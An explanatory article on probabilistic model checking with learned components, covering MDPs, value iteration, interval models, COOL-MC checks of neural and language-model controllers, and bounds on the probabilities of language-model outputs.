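# Learned components in probabilistic model checking

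## What probabilistic model checking computes and where learning enters it

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a system whose behaviour is partly random meets a requirement. The user supplies a mathematical model of the system, with explicit probabilities, and a requirement written in a formal logic, for instance that a robot never hits an obstacle or that a network delivers a message within a deadline. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that a run of the model meets the requirement by solving equations that cover every possible run, however rare, whereas simulation would estimate it from a sample of runs.

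The first probabilistic model checking algorithms date from the 1980s. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), their main purpose was to verify that randomised algorithms were correct. A typical example is Herman's protocol of 1990, in which computers in a ring pass tokens along at random until only one token remains. In 2005 McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting arrangement takes longest on average, and confirmed the conjecture for particular ring sizes with a model checker. A general proof took more than ten further years. The designer of such a protocol writes the probability of each random choice into the algorithm, so the probabilities in the model need little justification.

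A neural network that steers a vehicle or interprets a camera image comes with no such figures. It is a learned component, meaning a part of a system or its model that was produced by training on data. Including a learned component in the calculation takes extra work, and the computed probability can be no more reliable than that work.

### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

The simplest model is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier ones. For example, a board game with dice and no decisions is a Markov chain.

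A Markov decision process, or MDP, models a system that involves decisions. The action chosen in each state sets the probabilities of the next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function P that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. The definition also attaches a reward to each action, for questions about expected cost or time. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action in every state.

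A policy is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. It may use only the current state or the whole history, and it may choose at random. Applying a policy to an MDP gives a Markov chain, called the induced chain. A neural controller is a policy because it is a network that maps states to actions, so checking it means checking the chain it induces.

In a design problem, the choices in an MDP belong to the engineer, who wants the best policy. In protocol analysis, they may represent the order in which processes run or an attacker's moves, and then the worst policy matters.

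For example, a robot is approaching an obstacle, and its goal is on the far side. Its three states are approaching, goal and crash, and a run ends when it reaches goal or crash. While approaching, the robot can move fast or slow.

| Action | Still approaching | Goal | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Engineers write most requirements on such models in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson proposed for Markov chains in 1994 and Bianco and de Alfaro extended to MDPs a year later. The formula P≤0.05 [F crash] means that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.05, where F stands for "at some point in the future". F≤2 restricts the claim to the first two steps. The operator U means "until", so ¬hazard U goal describes runs that avoid the hazard until they reach the goal. Formulas can be nested, and a checker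 works from the innermost outwards, marking the states where each subformula holds. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen explain in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking* that, under the standard reading, a probability bound holds in a state of an MDP only if it holds under every policy. Users can also ask for a number instead of a yes or no. For example, the query Pmax=? [F crash] returns the highest crash probability that any policy produces.

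### Solving the query

The probability of ever entering a given set of states is a reachability probability, and checkers reduce many more complicated requirements to it. Suppose the robot always moves slowly, and let x be its probability of ever crashing, starting from the approaching state. It crashes at once with probability 0.02. With probability 0.50 it is back where it was, with the same probability x still ahead of it. So

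x = 0.02 + 0.50x,

which gives x = 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. The per-step risk of 2% becomes an eventual risk of 4% because half of all steps settle nothing. A Markov chain with a thousand undecided states gives a thousand linear equations in a thousand unknowns, and the checker solves them together.

With the choice of action left open, each equation acquires a maximum or a minimum. For the highest probability of reaching a target set, the value x(s) of a state s is 1 inside the target and 0 where no policy can reach it. For every other state,

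x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For the robot this reads x = max(0.10, 0.02 + 0.50x), with solution 0.10: the worst policy moves fast. Replacing the maximum by a minimum gives the best case, 0.04, by always moving slowly.

Most checkers solve these equations by value iteration. They start from a crude guess, commonly 0 for every state outside the target, put the guess into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. For the robot's best case the successive values are 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 and 0.0375, and the distance to 0.04 halves each time. (The values have a meaning of their own: 0.03 is the probability that the slow robot crashes within two steps.)

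Policy iteration finds the same answer by testing changes to a policy. It might begin with "always fast", which has value 0.10, and test taking one slow step before a fast one. That gives 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.07, which is lower, so it switches to "always slow", recomputes the value as 0.04, finds no further improvement and stops. Linear programming states the problem as an optimisation, here finding the largest x with x ≤ 0.10 and x ≤ 0.02 + 0.50x. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares all three families of algorithms on three benchmark sets and recommends an "optimistic" variant of value iteration as a sensible default, though rounding and careless stopping rules can make the printed number inaccurate.

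Suppose the robot's controller moves fast with probability 0.2 at each step and slowly otherwise. Its crash probability x satisfies x = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (0.02 + 0.50x), which gives x = 0.06. This controller therefore fails the requirement P≤0.05 [F crash], which the always-slow controller meets.

The worst case, 0.10, is cruder but requires less knowledge, because it holds for any controller, including an unexamined neural network, as long as the table of probabilities is right. The analyst has to know what the controller does to lower the figure to 0.06. The best case gives no assurance about a given controller. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game of about 22,500 states, in which players race a raven to pick all the fruit. The policy with the best chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with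 probability 0.77, while a policy designed for cherries does so with probability 0.91.

### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

The exact transition probabilities are often unknown. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, so it describes a family of MDPs. A checker can then compute the result for the least favourable MDP in the family, the most favourable, or both.

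Suppose that for slow movement the probability of still approaching lies between 0.45 and 0.55, that of reaching the goal between 0.43 and 0.53, and that of crashing between 0.01 and 0.03. The three must add up to 1, so they cannot all take their worst values. Suilen and colleagues give a procedure for choosing them. It starts every outcome at its lower bound, which leaves 0.11 to distribute, and raises the worst outcome first. Crashing rises to 0.03, leaving 0.09. Still approaching is the next worst, because the robot can still crash later, so it takes the remaining 0.09 and rises to 0.54. The goal stays at 0.43. The always-slow robot then crashes with probability 0.03/0.46, about 0.065. Distributing the 0.11 in the opposite order gives 0.01/0.54, about 0.019. In a larger model the checker repeats this distribution in every state at every round of value iteration, because the ranking of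 outcomes shifts as the values change.

An uncertainty of one percentage point in the crash probability, and five in the other two, thus turns 0.04 into a range whose upper end is more than three times its lower end. The board game shows the same sensitivity. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of each die face, 1/6, with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best chance of winning, previously 0.63, became 0.43 when the die probabilities were least favourable to the players and 0.80 when they were most favourable. They remark that this small change to the die matters far more than the players' strategy.

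Interval MDPs treat the ranges for different states and actions as independent, but real uncertainties are often related. Parker (2025), in *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle in unknown ocean currents, where one unknown affects many transitions. Ignoring these dependencies leaves the worst-case bound valid but can make it pessimistic, since it may combine values that never occur together. Modelling them is computationally difficult. Suilen and colleagues list evaluating a policy under general dependencies as NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

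### Abstraction and soundness

The number of states grows rapidly with the number of variables in a system. In benchmarks reported by Baier and colleagues, the checker Storm solved models of up to about 130 million states within a 10,000-second limit when it stored every state separately. With a compressed representation, it solved a model with two billion states in 26 minutes. A robot whose distance to the obstacle is a real number has infinitely many states, so a checker cannot store them all individually.

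Abstraction makes a model smaller by merging many concrete states into one. Suppose the slow robot's crash probability per step rises from 0.01 far from the obstacle to 0.03 close to it, with the other two outcomes varying within the ranges above. Merging all distances into a single approaching state produces the interval MDP just solved. The true overall crash probability therefore lies between 0.019 and 0.065, whatever the distance at each step.

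A method is sound if the bound it reports always contains the true value, given its stated assumptions. Because the merged state's ranges cover every distance, the abstraction is sound, and a requirement of at most 0.07 holds for the concrete robot too. The abstract model cannot show whether a requirement of at most 0.05 holds, because the upper bound exceeds 0.05 and the lower bound does not. Refinement splits abstract states that are too coarse, here perhaps into "far" and "near", each with narrower ranges, and the checker runs again. Baier and colleagues cite a queueing system where a hand-made abstraction cut 10^278 concrete states to 1.2 million and still gave timed probabilities correct to six decimals.

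Soundness guarantees the bound only if the assumptions hold. If a wet floor raises the robot's crash probability to 0.05 per step, the upper bound of 0.065 is false for that robot, even though the calculation contains no mistake.

### The tools, and a shift towards robots

Two open-source checkers, PRISM and Storm, appear throughout the research. PRISM is older. Its development began in Birmingham in 1998 and its first public release was in 2001, according to a PRISM (2024) presentation. It has its own language for describing models, which Storm and other tools also accept. Storm is about a decade old and is designed for speed and for use from Python programs, so that researchers can call it repeatedly inside a larger procedure. Both are still under active development. The PRISM (2026) download page lists version 4.11, of 9 October 2026, as current, and the Storm (2026) announcement of version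 1.13.0 lists new functions for interval models, which PRISM has handled since July 2023.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 application papers from PRISM's bibliography by subject and year. Early papers covered randomised algorithms and communication protocols, and later ones also covered security, biology and safety-critical hardware. They see a clear shift in recent years from verifying a finished design to computing a policy that meets a specification, most visibly in robotics. Mobile robots in offices and care homes have run such policies, which were recomputed as the robots' maps changed. In a sea trial, policies from a model checker outperformed hand-designed ones at collecting data from underwater sensors. They list machine-learning components among the challenges this work has brought.

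### Three places for a learned component

Parker distinguishes learning that supports modelling or verification from learning inside the system being verified. The supporting kind covers two jobs, and it helps to treat them separately because they fail in different ways.

In one of them, learning supplies the model. One group that Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe fitted an MDP to records of professional football matches, with probabilities for moving the ball between areas of the pitch, and used a checker to find where passing and shooting are effective. Another extracted behaviour patterns of diabetes patients with insulin pumps from clinical data and computed how a change of pattern would affect their blood sugar. For the robot, someone might count crashes in a log of slow approaches and estimate the crash probability as 0.02. An error in that estimate changes the answer. If the true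 figure is 0.04, and the chance of still approaching remains 0.50, the eventual crash probability is 0.08, not 0.04.

Learning can also produce part of the system itself. The robot may have a neural controller that picks fast or slow, or a perception network that reports from a camera image whether an obstacle is present. If the analyst misjudges what the network does, the result can be wrong even when the physics in the table is accurate. Language models are also learned parts of the system when their output is the behaviour under study.

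The remaining job for a learned component is to propose something that the checker then tests. Suppose a network suggests 0.045 as an upper bound on the slow robot's crash probability. Substituting 0.045 into the right-hand side of the equation gives 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.045 = 0.0425. This is no larger than the proposal, and any number with that property is at least 0.04, so the bound holds. A proposal of 0.035 gives 0.0375, which is larger, so the checker rejects it. However the network produced its proposal, a bad one can waste computing time but cannot make a false bound pass a correct test. Learning can also guide the search. Baier and colleagues describe a method that used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to skip states that contribute almost nothing to the answer. On a protocol with 10^13 states, it visited fewer than 2,000 and still guaranteed a precision of one in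 a million.

The other two uses have no such built-in test. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) notes that verification results depend strongly on how faithfully the Markov model, and above all its transition probabilities, represents the system. So for any computed probability, we need to establish what evidence links the checked model to the learned part.

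Evidence about a learned component varies in strength. If the robot has finitely many states, an analyst can run its controller in every one and record the action, which yields the induced chain exactly. If there are too many states for that, the analyst may be able to prove what the network does across a whole region of inputs. Logs of the robot approaching obstacles give ranges for the transition probabilities that hold with a stated confidence, if the logs come from the conditions in which the robot will run. For a camera network, the usual evidence is an error rate on test images, such as how often it misses an obstacle at each distance. If nobody can write down a usable model of the learned component, the analyst can only simulate the complete system many times, or watch it in operation, and count the outcomes.

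## Running a neural controller in every reachable state

An analyst who runs a neural controller in every state the system can reach doesn't have to estimate anything about the network. The method requires a finite number of states and a controller whose action depends only on the current state.

### Building the chain one query at a time

Frozen Lake, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in one corner of a slippery four-by-four grid and has to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner without falling through a hole in the ice.

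| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

In each cell the controller chooses to move up, down, left or right. The agent moves in that direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3. A move off the edge leaves it where it is.

The procedure starts with a model that contains only cell 0. It inputs this cell to the network and records the output action, say up. Moving up or sliding left leaves the agent in cell 0, and sliding right takes it to cell 1. The procedure therefore adds cell 1 and two transitions from cell 0, one to cell 1 with probability 1/3 and one back to cell 0 with probability 2/3. It leaves out cell 4, because the agent could get there only after an action that the network did not output. Next it queries the network in cell 1, adds the successors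 of that action, and continues until it has queried every cell in the model. If the network also outputs up in cells 1, 2 and 3, the agent never leaves the top row. The finished chain then has four states and ten transitions, and building it takes four queries. A model checker can then compute the probability of any PCTL requirement on the chain.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool of the same name that works this way. The tool calls the network from inside Storm while Storm builds the model. Some earlier methods translated the network into an optimisation problem, which restricted them to certain architectures. COOL-MC needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any function from states to actions.

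### What the cost depends on

The procedure queries the network once per reachable state. A bigger network makes each query slower, but it adds no states and does not make the checker's equations harder to solve. The figures below, from the 2022 experiments, compare the full MDP with the chain that a trained network induced.

| Task | States, MDP | States, chain | Transitions, MDP | Transitions, chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
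|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 152 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 3,182,592 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |

How much the controller shrinks the model varies. The taxi follows a few routes and enters 3% of the states. In collision avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles, and its chain has 100³ states, one for every way of placing three objects on 100 cells. The controller ruled out none of these arrangements, but it removed three quarters of the transitions. That was enough for Storm to check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, whereas it ran out of memory on the full MDP. On a 12×12 grid, with almost three million states, the check failed even for the chain.

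Storm computes a value for every state of the chain, which helps to locate a fault. The trained Frozen Lake controller fell into the water with probability 0.18, and only from cell 6, where it picked left, towards the hole in cell 5. Picking left towards a hole is reasonable here because cell 6 has a hole on either side. Picking up or down would give a 2/3 chance of sliding into one of them, compared with 1/3 for picking left.

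The tool can also test a controller under conditions that were absent from its training. Gross and colleagues ran taxi controllers in cars with different tank sizes. They also modelled a car without an exact fuel gauge by merging fuel levels 8, 9 and 10 and allowing any action the network selects at one of those levels. Some states then have several possible actions, so the result is an MDP again, and the checker computes a best and a worst case.

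### Controllers that choose at random

Many training algorithms produce a network that gives each action a probability and then draws one. The 2022 version of COOL-MC recorded only the most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced this shortcut. Their procedure follows every action that has a probability above zero and weights the outcomes:

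P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over the actions a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks a in state s. It is the same calculation that gave 0.06 for the robot that moved fast one time in five.

The shortcut can fail completely. In Crazy Climber, a game in which a climber avoids falling objects, it gave a collision probability of 0, while the weighted chain gave 1. Even rare mistakes can produce this gap when the requirement has no time limit, because a climber with a one in a thousand chance of a fatal move at every step will almost surely make one eventually. On the other tasks, a road-crossing game and a small version of collision avoidance, the two methods gave the same results to the reported precision.

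The correct answer took longer to compute. For Crazy Climber, the number of states rose from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds. Building and checking the whole MDP without the network took 0.4 seconds, so nearly all of the 1,313 seconds were spent running the network and building the chain from its outputs. In every test, the random controller could reach all the states of the full model, as expected, because networks of this kind usually give every action at least a small probability.

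### Language models in the controller's place

Because the procedure needs only answers, a language model can supply them. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, added two pieces of software around the model. An encoder turns the current state into a prompt, and a parser turns the reply into an action. The controller is the whole sequence,

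π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where I is the encoder, f the language model and O the parser. If the parser finds no valid action in the reply, it can fall back on a default. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt would always produce the same reply.

The Frozen Lake prompt described the grid, holes and slipping, and gave the current position. The model had to reply with the name of one action. In the Taxi task it had to avoid running out of fuel, and in Stock Market it had to buy, sell or hold without losing all its money and stocks. The table gives the probability of failure in each task, and its last row shows the results for a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

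| Controller | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Gross and colleagues conclude that the language models generally did worse than the trained controllers. Mistral appears to be an exception on Frozen Lake, with a perfect score for avoiding the water, but it never left the top row and so could never reach the frisbee. Its chain had four states and ten transitions, and on this map the only controller that stays dry within four states is the one that always chooses up. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives 0.822 as the highest possible probability of reaching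 the frisbee, so the trained controller's 0.18 risk of falling in is about the least that a serious attempt involves. The until formula from the previous section, here ¬water U frisbee, would have given Mistral a score of 0. Avoiding bankruptcy is a weak test for the same reason, since a trader who only ever holds cannot go bankrupt.

The Taxi comparison is also uneven. The trained controller had learned to carry passengers and visited 252 states. The language models were prompted only to get the taxi to the gas station, with no mention of passengers, and their chains had 6 or 11 states. With three of the five models, the taxi still ran out of fuel with probability 1.

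Querying a language model is slow. DeepSeek-R1, the smallest of the five, needed 15,276 seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. This is probably because it writes out long reasoning before it answers. The trained network's chain took less than a second.

### Later results with larger models

All five were small open models run on one local machine, so their scores don't indicate how well the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Few people seem to have adopted the method since. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no study in its collection that applied this kind of PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents.

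The closest later result gives the language model a different job. In November 2026 Gross had two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write the weights of a small neural controller directly as numbers, without any training. This is possible because simple networks can express rules exactly. With relu(z) defined as the larger of z and 0, the expression

relu(x − 3) − relu(x − 4)

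equals 1 when a whole number x is at least 4, and 0 otherwise, so two artificial neurons can test whether a taxi has four units of fuel. The language model read the full description of the MDP, decided on a strategy and translated it into such weights. COOL-MC then checked the resulting network in the usual way.

On versions of the same three tasks, all 18 runs produced, on the first attempt, a controller with the highest possible probability of success, which was 0.822 on Frozen Lake. The requirements were to succeed, not merely to avoid failure, so a controller that stood still would have scored 0. The result is much stronger than the 2025 result, but the models also had more information because the prompt included the environment's code. Gross notes that Frozen Lake is a well-known benchmark that may have been in the models' training data. The largest environment had 16,496 states.

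The same experiments show why it matters which states a test covers. One requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network picked an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet met the requirement with probability 1 because its mistakes were in states the taxi never entered. The language model then edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0, which can happen if the network picks even one wrong action on the taxi's usual route. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model repaired the network.

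Changing the task exposed other faults. Six networks completed two taxi jobs with probability 1. On a version with three jobs, four of these networks, unchanged, completed all three with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The two-job check could not have revealed this because it ended before the states where those two networks failed.

### What "exact" means here

Papers on this method often call its results exact, in contrast to estimates from simulation. The results are exact for the chain that the procedure built, apart from a small numerical error in the solver. Whether they also hold for a deployed system depends on everything used to build the chain.

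The environment model is one such ingredient. A bridge-maintenance study, *COOL-MC* (2026), computed a 3.55% probability of bridge failure under a trained controller and states that the guarantee applies to the modelled MDP. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checked a treatment controller on an MDP derived from about 17,000 patient records. The controller achieved the highest survival probability possible in that model. Further analysis showed that it relied mainly on the doses already given and much less on the patient's changing condition, which might fail with patients unlike those in the data.

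When the controller is a language model, the checker verifies the model together with its encoder and parser. DeepSeek-R1's perfect Taxi score comes from a chain of six states, and the model's reply was faulty in two of them, so the parser's default action may account for part of the score. Rewording the prompt creates a new controller, and the analyst has to build the chain again.

Fixing the seed is the most fragile of these conditions. A seed controls the random draw of words but not rounding errors in the arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can differ between runs even when the model always takes the most probable next token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that on a shared server, the result can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. *Reproducibility is the New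 Copyleft* (2026) describes a remedy, demonstrated by Thinking Machines Lab, with which an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but throughput was about 61.5% lower. The 2025 study avoided shared servers by running its models locally, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also lists hardware among the causes of variation, so another machine might not reproduce the same chain.

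A deployed model that can answer the same prompt differently on different visits is a random controller, and building the chain from one answer per state repeats the shortcut that failed on Crazy Climber. The weighted method would need the probability of each action. The software in the 2025 study did not expose the model's word probabilities, and calculating an action's probability from them requires following the text token by token. An operator could instead save the recorded answers and deploy them as a lookup table, for which the computed probability holds. Networks with fixed weights, including those that a language model wrote, largely avoid the problem.

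Continuous positions or speeds rule the method out altogether and call for proofs over whole regions of inputs.

### Controllers with memory

A controller that cannot observe the full state often needs memory, for example to keep track of an obstacle that has passed out of view. A recurrent neural network stores this memory in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from one step to the next. Such a network might go left on its first visit to cell 6 and right on its second, so recording one action per cell is no longer enough to describe it. A language-model agent that keeps its earlier messages in the prompt can also act differently when it returns to the same cell.

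The procedure still works in principle if each state of the chain consists of both the cell and the controller's memory. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a recurrent controller running at fixed numerical precision is already a finite-state machine. The difficulty is the number of possible states, because a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2^1024 possible values, and every random outcome can lead to a new one. With three outcomes per step, ten steps can produce 59,049 different histories, whereas the memoryless Frozen Lake controller needed only 14 states.

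One way around this is to replace the network with a simpler controller that has only a few memory values. Carr, Jansen and Topcu proposed extracting such controllers from recurrent networks in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020). Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues made the approach work on much larger problems in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They train a recurrent network, record its observations and actions in many simulated runs, and fit a small controller that reproduces those actions as closely as possible. Storm then checks the chain of pairs. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, an extracted controller with three memory values reached the target with probability 0.58, compared with 0.61 for the network in 512 simulated runs and 0.40 for a controller from a leading conventional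 solver.

The value of 0.58 was verified for the extracted controller, so an operator would have to install that one. Extraction sometimes causes a larger loss. When one controller had to handle a whole family of environments, Hudák and colleagues found a wider gap on some problems, and in one case they traced it to the limit on memory.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the original network and accept an approximate answer. They prove that calculating the exact share of feasible memory values that lead to a bad action is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Their method instead samples memory values and uses a second network to filter out those that no real history would produce. On a 4×4 navigation task, it estimated in 0.03 seconds that 1.42% of feasible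 memory values led to a colliding move. An exact calculation gave 1.44% but took almost four minutes. Without the filter, the estimate was 23.87%. On a 16×16 grid, the exact calculation did not finish in 45 minutes, while sampling gave 0.79%, with a margin of 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence.

These percentages are shares of the possible memory values in a given state. Every value counts equally, however often it occurs in operation, so the percentages do not give the probability that a run ends in a crash.

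## Treating text generation as a Markov chain

When a language model acts as a controller, only the action it names matters. Other requirements concern the text itself, such as a requirement that a generated manufacturing plan list its operations in a workable order. To check these, the analyst treats the generation of the text as the run. Every probability comes from the network, so the analyst does not need a model of an environment.

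An autoregressive model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws a marker that ends the text.

Text generation is a Markov chain whose states are prefixes. Each step adds one token to the prefix, with the probability that the model gives that token. The next step depends only on the current state because that state contains everything written so far. Every step makes the text longer, so the chain is a tree and never returns to an earlier state. A checker can therefore work backwards from the finished texts in a single pass, without value iteration.

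### Pruning the tree

The full tree is far too large to build. A vocabulary of 53 tokens gives about 418 million sequences of five tokens, and one of 2,700 tokens gives about 1.4 × 10^17. But most of these sequences are very improbable. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) ran several models on 153 prompts and found that the three most probable tokens of Google's Gemma models had a combined probability of about 90% on average.

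*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) keeps a token only if its probability after the current prefix is at least 0.5%. The probability of the other tokens goes to an end state called LOW_PROB, as does any path whose total probability falls below 1 in 10,000. Finished texts go to SUCCESS, paths that break the grammar of the output go to INVALID, and paths still unfinished after 20 tokens go to TRUNCATED. The probabilities of the kept tokens are not scaled up to add to 1, so the end states show exactly how much probability the pruning removed.

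For example, suppose a model writes plans for making metal parts, and the analyst keeps tokens with a probability of at least 0.05.

| Prefix | Probability of reaching it | Stop | Kept continuations | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | cast 0.90, forge 0.08 | 0.02 |
| cast | 0.90 | 0.25 | mill 0.70 | 0.05 |
| forge | 0.08 | 0.95 | none | 0.05 |
| cast, mill | 0.63 | 0.90 | none | 0.10 |

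The pruned tree contains three finished plans. "Cast" has probability 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225, "forge" has 0.076, and "cast, mill" has 0.567, which makes 0.868 in total. The pruned probability is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.63 × 0.10 = 0.132.

The probability that a plan includes milling is therefore at least 0.567. It is at most 0.567 + 0.132 = 0.699, which would be the true value if every pruned plan included milling.

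### The interval theorem

Spieker and colleagues prove this for any requirement that a checker can judge on finished texts. Let R be the total probability of the retained texts that meet the requirement, and Q the total pruned probability. Then

R ≤ true probability ≤ R + Q.

The proof divides the texts that the full model can write into those that stay inside the pruned tree to their end and those that leave it at exactly one point. A text that stays has the same probability in the tree as in the model, so R is part of the true value. The texts that leave have a total probability of Q, and anywhere from none to all of them may meet the requirement. If no continuation can repair a broken prefix, the texts counted in INVALID cannot meet the requirement, and the analyst can leave their probability out of Q.

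The lower bound can miss violations. All three plans in the example correctly start with an operation that gives the part its shape, so the checker returns a probability of 0 for a badly ordered plan, but the theorem only places the true value between 0 and 0.132. If the model starts one plan in a hundred with grinding, which is a finishing operation, pruning removes those plans and the checker misses the violation. A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce a violation. To show that the probability of a violation is below a given level, the analyst needs a small enough upper bound, which requires a small Q.

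### Manufacturing plans

In their first case study, Spieker and colleagues checked an existing planning model, a small version of GPT-2 with four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens. The model maps six features of a part, such as its geometry and surface finish, to a sequence of operations. These features can describe 7,840 different parts. The model's developers had released eight versions, trained on between 1% and 70% of these parts. Spieker and colleagues built one chain for each version and test part, for a total of 37,554. PRISM ran 262,878 checks on these chains without a failure. On an Apple laptop chip, the checks took less than a second per part for well-trained versions.

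Accuracy in the table below is the share of test parts for which the model reproduces the reference plan when it always picks the most probable token. The last column gives the share of test parts with a lower bound of at least 0.90 on the probability of a correctly ordered plan.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Mean states per chain | Mean retained success | Parts at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
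| 1% | 47.8% | 934 | 0.128 | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 55 | 0.629 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 16 | 0.845 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 16 | 0.907 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 16 | 0.949 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 18 | 0.974 | 100% |

The version trained on 15% of the parts had perfect test accuracy, but on average 9.3% of its probability lay outside the retained plans. This figure measures how much of the model's behaviour the check left unexamined, and is not an error rate. The pruned plans may be valid alternatives, and the theorem places the average probability of a valid plan between 0.907 and 1. Accuracy does not reflect the unexamined share because it is computed from only one plan per part.

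The last column gives what Spieker and colleagues call population coverage, the share of test parts whose lower bound reaches the threshold. The share whose true value reaches the threshold is therefore at least this large. The figure applies to other parts only if the test set is representative.

Coverage also depends on the temperature used to sample from the model. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while one above 1 spreads it more evenly. For the 30% and 70% versions, coverage stayed at 97% or more up to temperature 1 and fell sharply at 1.3.

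The same probabilities can be used to predict the results of repeated sampling. If one draw gives an ordered plan with probability p, at least one of N draws does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For the 1% version at temperature 0.5, this formula predicts that ten draws yield an ordered plan for practically every part and the reference plan for 56% of parts, compared with 47% when the model always picks its most probable token. At temperature 1, it predicts that ten draws yield an ordered plan for only 52% of parts.

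The checker found no badly ordered plans among those retained for versions trained on at least 10% of the parts. It did find bad ordering in the version trained on 1%, and a shortest-path search extracted the most likely example, a plan that began with grinding and had a probability of 0.35%.

### What refinement tightened

Refinement here means restoring pruned branches, starting with those that carry the most probability. Suppose the 0.10 pruned after "cast, mill" in the small tree includes drilling with probability 0.04, and the plan always stops after drilling. Restoring that branch moves 0.63 × 0.04, or about 0.025, from the pruned probability to the retained probability, so Q falls from 0.132 to 0.107.

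Spieker and colleagues restored five branches per round for five rounds, on 50 parts for each version of the planning model. The median LOW_PROB probability fell from 0.090 to 0.067 for the 15% version, from 0.027 to 0.021 for the 70% version, and only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version. No median came near the target of 0.001. The interval for a valid plan narrowed only because its lower bound rose. The upper bound stayed at or near 1 because almost none of these versions' probability went to INVALID.

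Lowering the token threshold from 0.5% to 0.01% had a similarly limited effect on the 70% version. LOW_PROB fell from 2.5% to 1.9% and then stopped falling. Spieker and colleagues attribute the remainder to valid alternative plans that are each very improbable. This is plausible for a model with perfect accuracy, but the chain cannot be used to confirm it because the checker never examined those plans.

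### Molecules

The second case study used a GPT-2 model that generates molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a string of characters. The model has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short beginnings, such as a single carbon atom, and used the chemistry program RDKit to check whether each finished string described a possible molecule.

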